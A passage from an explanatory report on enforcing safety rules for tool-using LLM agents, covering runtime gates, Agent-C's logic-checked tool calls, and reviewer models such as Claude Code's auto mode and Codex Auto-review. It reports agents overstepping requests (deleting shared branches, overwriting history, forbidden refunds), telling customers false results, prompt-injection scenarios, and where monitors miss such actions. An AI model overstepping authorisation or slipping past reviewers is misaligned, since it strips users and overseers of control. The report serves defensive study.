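Developers can make the payment rule enforceable by turning it into a precondition. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses five general duties this way, for instance by requiring an approval or confirmation before any payment. A gate can check this by looking back through the record. But this changes the rule, because confirming in advance that a payment is wanted does not tell the recipient afterwards that the money has arrived.

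### When blocking does harm

Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect. Ray acknowledges that this leaves out delays, retries and any influence on what the agent does next. The assumption also means the theorem's guarantee covers only the harms that the rule describes.

Suppose the shop's agent is moving the orders to a new database. It plans to close the shop to customers, copy the orders, delete the old database, connect the website to the new one and reopen the shop. The gate permits the first three steps but blocks the fourth, because changes to the live website need approval and nobody is on duty. Every action that ran was permitted, and the gate was sound in Ray's sense, but the shop is closed and its website still relies on the deleted database.

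Adding a rule that the shop must eventually reopen does not help, because that is a liveness property. "The shop must reopen within an hour" is a safety property, but blocking cannot enforce it either, just as halting could not enforce Schneider's 60-second limit.

An agent can also cause harm by failing to act. Suppose an agent discovers that a customer list went to the wrong address, and the shop has a duty to tell the people affected. If the agent only notes the error, the gate has no proposed action to check. If it writes to the customers, the gate might block the messages because they contain personal data and the addresses are not on the approved list, which would put the shop in breach of its duty to tell them.

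*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a necessary safety action that an agent has not carried out. The paper examines coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Of the GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code, 57% had unfulfilled obligations and 30% had forbidden actions. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" function to a web application but no check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working.

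The split between the two categories is imprecise because a language model assigned the labels, and the same failure can often fit either category. For example, leaving out the expiry check is an omission, but submitting a login system without one could count as a forbidden action. The results also cover only code, and the balance may differ for other kinds of work. Still, they are good evidence that a gate can approve every step of a session that ends badly.

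A gate can catch some of these failures when the agent tries to finish. An agent normally has to signal that it has finished, and the harness can treat this signal as a proposed action. The rule "eventually delete the unencrypted copy" then becomes "do not finish while the unencrypted copy exists", which is a safety property. The gate can enforce this rule if it can determine what remains to be done.

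Feng and colleagues found that models are poor at identifying unfulfilled obligations. Their test set contains 120 runs with such obligations and 120 without. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the obligations, and no existing model produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had any. Three models built as safety guards found at most 6%. Early obligations were easier to miss. Five models found an average of 43% of the obligations when at most four actions followed the earliest one, and 25% when more than sixteen did.

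They then trained their own model, ObligationGuard, which found 58%. When a coding agent first tried to finish, ObligationGuard read the session and gave the agent a list of what was missing. Across 186 tasks, the share with working, secure code rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% after a general reminder to recheck for safety problems. Of 39 solutions that had worked but were insecure, 16 became secure, 20 remained insecure and 3 stopped working. The list helps if the agent can act on it and does, but the agent never receives it if the session crashes or runs out of money before the agent tries to finish.

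### Deadlines

Giving a duty a deadline turns it into a safety property, but enforcing it requires something that can perform the duty when time runs out. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that can do this because, unlike Ray's gate, it can act without waiting for a proposal. One of its rules, taken from European data protection law, requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. If the system has not done so by the last moment, the tool orders the deletion itself.

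Hublet and colleagues sort events into those the tool can cause, those it can prevent, and those it can only observe. In their example, the tool can cause a deletion and prevent a use of data, but it can only observe whether a user has consented. The tool can therefore enforce the payment rule if the shop has to send a receipt within a day, because it can send the receipt itself, but not if the recipient's bank has to confirm, because it can only wait. The tool must also be able to receive a report, decide and respond between two ticks of its clock, which is easy with a limit of 30 days and much harder with one of 30 milliseconds.

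### Reversible staging

Another solution is to put off the irreversible step. The agent could have copied the orders while keeping the old database, tested the copy, and switched the website over in a single action at the end. If the check had blocked the agent at any point before the switch, the shop could have reopened with the old database. The edit automaton uses this method, which suits work on files and databases because software can keep changes in a separate copy.

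This approach works less well for payments. A gate could hold a payment until the agent has also proposed the confirmation, but not if the confirmation needs a reference number that the bank issues only after the payment. Falsely telling the agent that the payment has gone through is also risky, because the agent may repeat this to the customer.

### Fallbacks that complete a duty

When staging is impossible, doing nothing is not an adequate fallback. For the half-finished migration, the fallback might be to connect the website to the new database and reopen the shop, or to restore a backup. The right choice depends on how far the agent has got, so someone has to prepare a fallback for each step before the work begins.

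*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) partly automates this. Before any tool runs, a language model writes a plan with branches for different results. A program then tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck, that every call meets its tool's requirements, and that every path to completion obeys the rules, including duties to follow up, such as reading a file back after writing it. While the agent works, a gate checks each call. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another route. The system also checks for outstanding duties at the end.

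He and colleagues recorded no violations of their formal rules on 207 tasks with four models. This is expected because the gate enforces the same rules that the researchers use for scoring, some of which they corrected while auditing the results. The gate's effect on useful work is more informative. With the gate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline customer-service tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. No model completed more than 19% of a set of long tasks with files and documents.

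A proof that a good plan exists does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The proof also assumes that tools behave as their descriptions specify. If a tool's result contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the run. Aborting in the middle of a migration could leave the shop closed, as a badly timed block could.

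## Written rules that steer an agent to a permitted tool call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the agent's own model produce another.

### The rule language

Agent-C's rules describe which tool calls may occur, in what order and with which arguments. The language has five basic forms:

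| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | No deletion targets the folder `/root` |
| Exists | At least one call meets a condition | The agent creates resource 456 |
| Before | A call to one tool requires an earlier call to another | Open a file before reading it |
| After | A call to one tool requires a later call to another | Close a file after opening it |
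| Seq | Two calls both occur, in a given order | Use resource 123, then dispose of it |

Developers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". A Before rule has no effect in a session where the agent never reads a file, but a Seq rule requires both calls to happen.

Rules can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and the data that the tools hold. To let rules use that data, the tools' developers write small read-only functions that look up a fact, such as who owns an order. Without these functions, a rule about refunds could fail because nobody had mentioned in the conversation which card the customer had used.

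### How the solver checks a call

Agent-C keeps a trace, which is a record of every call so far with its arguments, its output and the facts looked up just before it ran. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "for every" and "there exists". The rule about opening files becomes:

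∀t: tool(t) = read ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = open and file(t′) = file(t)

In words, the agent must open a file before reading it. A program called Z3 then searches for a way to make the whole formula true. Suppose the agent has opened `report.txt` and now proposes to read `budget.txt`. No earlier step opened `budget.txt`, and nothing the agent does later can change that, so Z3 finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call.

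Z3 may fill in steps that have not happened yet, so Agent-C checks whether the session could still end in compliance. Under the rule about closing files, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state without closing the file. For rules like this one, which require a later action, Agent-C guarantees compliance only in sessions that end normally.

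Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 finds a solution. In the experiments, Z3 had two minutes for each check, and Agent-C rejected the call if time ran out. A timeout can therefore block a call that complies with the rules, but it can't let through one that breaks them. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the rules before a call, it also complies afterwards. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

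### Getting a different call from the model

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has access to these probabilities. With such a model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C erases that argument and the model tries again.
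3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts and runs Z3.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C erases it, makes the same violation less likely, and lets the model continue from the point just before the call.

Companies that sell access to closed models, such as Claude and GPT-5, do not provide the probabilities of all possible tokens. With these models, Agent-C has to wait for a complete call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and sends the whole prompt again, which is called backtracking.

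Both methods enforce the rules equally well, but resampling whole tool calls uses more tokens. Kamath and colleagues compared the methods on airline customer-service tasks using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Resampling increased the average input per model call from about 3,900 to 6,500 tokens and more than doubled the output. The agent also completed slightly fewer tasks with resampling, 36.7% compared with 39.3%.

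If the model produces no permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C substitutes a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which only records a message with the possible reasons for the failure. The model reads the message on its next turn and can then ask the customer for information, try something else or hand the case to a person.

With closed models, this message may be a large part of why the agent switches to a permitted call. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely output, so resending the same prompt will usually produce the same forbidden call.

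### Identifying the customer first

The experiments use τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and the agent has to help while following a company's policy. The retail policy requires the agent to identify every customer, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. One of Agent-C's rules therefore permits the agent to read an order only after a call that looks up a customer by email, and only if three conditions hold:

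- The look-up found a customer.
- The order exists.
- The order belongs to that customer.

In one session, a customer gives an order number and asks to exchange two kettles. Qwen3-8B immediately proposes to read the order. Agent-C rejects the call because the trace contains no customer look-up. On the next turn, the model identifies the customer by name and postcode, which the policy also accepts, and then completes the exchange.

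The ownership condition matters when a customer is dishonest. In another session, a customer identified herself correctly but asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order, claiming she had forgotten which email address she used. An agent guarded by AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, tried to read the order. Agent-C rejected the call because the customer did not own the order, and the agent passed the case to a person.

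The rule is still only as strong as the shop's policy. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can pass as that customer.

### Where a refund may go

The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but, without a safeguard, still attempted the PayPal refund. With Agent-C, the agent declined and referred the customer to a person.

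The rule that Kamath and colleagues give for this policy permits a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order or has a name containing "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the second condition is weaker than the policy because it does not check that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer.

In the broken lamp case, the planted note directed the refund to the attacker's gift card, and this rule would allow that refund. The error is in the rule, so Z3's proof would still hold. Checking whether the card belongs to the customer's account would fix the error. The refund tool might also catch the problem, but then the protection would come from the tool rather than the rule.

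### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Their two main measures are conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent follows the rules throughout, and utility, the share in which it follows the rules and completes the task.

With Agent-C, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The results by domain do not quite reproduce these utility figures, since weighting every ordinary task equally gives an increase from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5.

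The overall conformance figures combine ordinary and hostile tasks, which had very different results without Agent-C:

| Conformance without Agent-C | Retail | Airline | Hostile retail | Hostile airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 70% | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 71% | 78% |

An agent can break a rule without giving the attacker what they want. Claude both broke the rules and carried out the attacker's goal in 29% of the hostile retail tasks and 12% of the hostile airline tasks. With Agent-C, neither model ever did both.

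Agent-C can raise utility because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure. If Agent-C prevents the violation and the agent then finds a permitted way to finish, the task counts as a success. This did not happen often in the airline tasks. Claude broke the rules in 30% of them without Agent-C, but preventing every violation raised utility only from 42.0% to 43.5%.

### Comparison with AgentSpec and DynaGuard

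Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that reads a policy in plain English and judges whether an agent is following it. For this comparison they used open-weight models as agents. The results for the largest, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary tasks were:

| Safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
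| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec also applies fixed rules, so its lower conformance probably reflects what those rules covered. According to Kamath and colleagues, its rule language cannot express conditions on the data that tools hold, such as who owns an order. AgentSpec still had slightly higher utility than Agent-C on the airline tasks. DynaGuard rejected so many calls in the retail tasks that the agent did worse than with no safeguard. Kamath and colleagues used a version of DynaGuard with only 8 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about larger reviewer models.

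The comparison may also favour Agent-C because its developers wrote the rules for AgentSpec. They configured it only to reject calls, although it can also run a predefined action instead. Dantas and colleagues report much better results from Wang and colleagues' own tests, which used different tasks and rules. In those tests, they report, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling a physical body.

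Agent-C's checks take time. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard.

### Simple gates that raise task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that much simpler software can also raise task success. They studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. If an agent cancels a booking that is not eligible for cancellation, the tool reports success and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation went through. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

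Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, each a short function that reads the database before the agent changes it:

- The cancellation gate checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.
- The baggage gate checks how many free bags the customer may have and rejects the removal of bags.
- The passenger gate rejects any change in the number of passengers.
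- The last gate rejects changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

When a gate rejects a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can then try again. If a gate crashes, the call goes through. This avoids needless blocks, but the guarantee does not hold for those calls.

Across 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same result, an increase from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

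The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the smaller rise on the other 24 could be due to chance. The gates also raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment had only five runs per task, and the uncertainty range for the gain almost reaches zero.

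In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. A gate can help here even when the model has the policy, because the gate checks the database instead of relying on what the customer says. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16.

Reddy and colleagues then checked the rejections against the correct solution to each task. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate were wrong. In a test of five candidate gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any of the others raised it.

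They also tried gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but they attribute it largely to a bug that blocked corrected calls. A company that controls its own tools may do better to put the rule in the tools themselves.

The positive result comes from one domain, and Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had used while developing them. They did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. The gain may also be unusual, because Dantas and colleagues describe another study in which agents completed few tasks safely despite extensive blocking.

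### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's 100% means that the agents' tool calls satisfied the written rules in two simulated customer-service domains. This result is expected from the proof, so it is weak evidence for the first of the five premises, that the rule captures the harm.

Some of the policy doesn't concern tool calls. For instance, the retail policy forbids the agent to invent information or give subjective recommendations. An agent could do both in its messages to a customer, and no rule about tool calls would detect it.

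Other rules depend on records that the agent creates. The policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent cancels an order. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval. The rule then requires a call to this tool before the cancellation. An agent that misunderstood the customer, or trusted a planted note, could record an approval that nobody gave and still satisfy the rule. Accepting confirmations only from a trusted screen, as Sankar and colleagues do, would prevent this.

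### Translating a policy into rules

Someone also has to translate the company's policy into formal rules, and developers would like language models to do it. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their 2026 systematic review that this translation is the main bottleneck for formal safeguards. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct. If a rule is mistranslated, the checker can approve an unsafe plan and give false assurance.

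These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a certain order, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Planning software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after training on this kind of task. Many errors came from models adding object types that the problem's definitions did not use.

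The range in the review is out of date for leading models, which now do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave several models about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 translated 93% correctly, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated all of them correctly. The improvement is unlikely to come from easier problems, because the smaller GPT-4.1-mini translated only 27% correctly, or 42% with the example.

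Translation is less certain for problems involving time and quantities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced translations that matched the reference version in only 7% to 25% of these cases. Some of the mismatches may be correct translations, because the test requires almost the same encoding. The low match rates are still relevant to rules for agents, since spending caps and deadlines also involve quantities and time. Having another model check the translations may not help much either. When Rosa and colleagues examined 24 translations by hand, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts agreed with theirs on only 13.

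Planning problems also differ from company policies, and Kamath and colleagues have more direct evidence about policies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, descriptions of the tools, a list of available look-ups and one worked example, and asked it to write Agent-C's rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

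Rules with equal scores can still differ in what they permit. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for reading a customer's profile and consider both correct. The handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has identified. Claude's version requires only that an earlier look-up found some customer, so once a caller had given a valid email address, it would permit the agent to read anyone's profile.

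Claude also added six conditions about other tools, but joined them with "or", so an agent would have to violate all six before that part of the rule had any effect.

The ordinary tasks were unlikely to reveal the missing ownership check, because honest customers ask about their own accounts. The hostile tasks would test generated rules better, since some customers in those tasks ask for other people's orders.

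## A second model that approves or refuses actions

Agent-C can rely on written rules because a shop's refund policy is the same for every customer. Users of coding agents give a new instruction each time, and that instruction often determines whether an action is acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule against deleting shared branches would prevent the deletion, but it would also obstruct a user who explicitly asks for it.

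A reviewer model is a separate language model that approves or refuses the actions an agent proposes. It can read the user's request and judge, for example, whether "clean up" covers a particular deletion, so nobody has to write a rule for that case in advance.

Ray tested whether models take account of who asked for an action, using 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each call was shown in two contexts, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from untrusted tool output. The call was identical in both, so a rule based only on the call could not tell them apart. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the untrusted version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs and the trusted version as riskier in one. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same rating in 108 pairs.

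Using a model means giving up the robot's guarantee, because nobody can prove that a language model never approves a harmful action. Its miss rate has to be estimated from tests, and the estimate depends on who runs them and which actions they include.

### Approval fatigue

Agents traditionally find out what a user wants by asking before each risky action. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

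Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after answering many similar prompts. Prompts that give users little information contribute to it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In that paper's collection of 290 incident reports, user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these, and uninformative prompts to 31.

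Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit among OpenAI staff, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything.

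Asking a reviewer for approval more often may make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes this from a model of a reviewer who becomes less attentive with every request. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, since the paper did not observe real reviewers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they are poor evidence of what a user would want next time.

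### Two reviewers in use

Anthropic published its design for auto mode in March 2026 and made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August. By November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026 and describes how it works in *Auto-review*.

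| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as using the network or changing protected files |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
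| When automatic review gives way | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, tools that only read information run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and undo them with version control. A company's explicit bans and its rules requiring a prompt still apply, and Claude Code checks them before involving the reviewer.

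The harness removes the agent's explanations before the reviewer reads the session, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions usually arrive. Suppose the shop's support agent had such a reviewer. The reviewer would read the customer's message about a broken $40 lamp and the proposed $240 refund to a gift card, but not the planted note, and nothing in the customer's message would justify the refund.

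This design also hides useful facts from the reviewer. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback. When its engineers also gave the reviewer the agent's explanations and tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on their test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

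Auto mode's reviewer has a prompt with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs. Under this prompt, the reviewer should judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate what the script does. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

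The reviewer then decides in up to two stages:

1. It reads the session and answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs.
2. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. The action runs if this second decision is to allow it.

Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode rarely has to pay for the longer reasoning.

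Claude Code can also delegate part of a task to a second agent. Within that agent's session, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's, so everything the first agent asks for would appear authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the delegation before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the delegation with the user's original request.

Auto-review lets Codex run commands and edit files freely inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, and it can look up missing facts with read-only commands, although it rarely does. It has more information than auto mode's reviewer, but it also reads tool outputs that an attacker may have written.

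Both products tell the agent why an action was refused so that it can look for a safer route. If refusals accumulate, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if there is no user, while Codex stops the current turn. A Codex user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again. If Claude Code's reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run, whereas Reddy and colleagues' airline gates would let it run.

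### Auto mode's results by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. It used three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False-block rate, real traffic | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
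|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn refusals, so it reduces false blocks and increases misses. Here it removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions.

The 17% is 9 misses in only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) Anthropic's engineers also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the reviewer reads, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and harmful actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a model to recognise too.

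The reviewer is a model so that it can judge what the user intended, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the reviewer's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

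### Testers compared with auto mode

A miss rate of 17% would be an improvement for someone who approves everything, but Anthropic concedes it could be worse for someone who reads every command carefully. In August, the company published a study of how people actually behave.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for Anthropic to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

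The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 others, and testers stopped only 6 of those, or 5%. The remaining 110, about 10% of all commands, would have passed both. In this study, a tired person approving prompts would have added very little to auto mode.

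The difference is large enough that approval fatigue is almost certainly real, but 13.6% probably underestimates what people can do, because the testers had no code or customers of their own at risk. Anthropic also published no false-block rate for either the testers or auto mode, so the results cover only one kind of error. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that the other 11% of commands would still have run.

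People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions involving, for example, email, purchases and files, and 7 of them went beyond the request. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the group deciding on each action blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 54% for automated review and 40% for standing rules.

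The two studies are compatible. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to catch a single command among dozens of technical prompts, and didn't know to look for it. The better guide depends on the work, but a developer's day with a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's test. Yan's third group did worst because participants mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved the action when the prompt appeared.

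### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode. All were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

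Of these comparisons, only this one concerns actual harm, but users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, for example on live systems, where Anthropic recommends human review. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents no harm. Randomly assigning users to modes would settle both points.

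Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the successful attacks and gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

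Because this test used attacks that Anthropic had not seen, it is better evidence than a vendor's test on its own examples. The attacks are still artificial, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The three figures for auto mode, 17% in March and 11% and 7% in August, come from different kinds of actions, so they do not form a trend.

### Auto-review's results

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of these refusals, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the same work would have interrupted the user 720 times.

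The snapshot shows how little Auto-review interrupts people, but not how often it misses harmful actions, since nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate false blocks, Trębacz and colleagues took requests that employees had approved and found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. But if some of those employees approved requests without reading them, as OpenAI suspects its users do, a few of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals.

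To measure misses, OpenAI used test sets in which the harmful actions were known. The results are in terms of recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cases of overeager behaviour | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The 99.3% recall covers only attacks that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that were not serious enough to refuse, and say that researchers often agreed. For MonitoringBench, a session counted as caught if the reviewer refused any action in it. This is an easier standard than catching each harmful action, because a refusal could come after some of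 the damage or concern a different step.

The overeager cases are the most comparable to auto mode's 52, but the figures of 9.7% and 17% do not show that Auto-review is the better reviewer, because OpenAI's cases were artificial, Anthropic's were real, and each company decided for itself what counted as overeager.

### A comparison on 72 injection scenarios

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. The comparison used 72 scenarios in which hostile text in a tool's output was meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out sensitive data. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. It tested the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5.

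| Agent | Attack success without review | Attack success with review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attack succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode, but almost none succeeded without it either, so the test could show very little about what the reviewer adds. Anthropic says the results should be read mainly as a measurement of the underlying models. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it reduced successful attacks by about 69%, a considerable effect but much weaker than OpenAI's recall of 99.3% might suggest.

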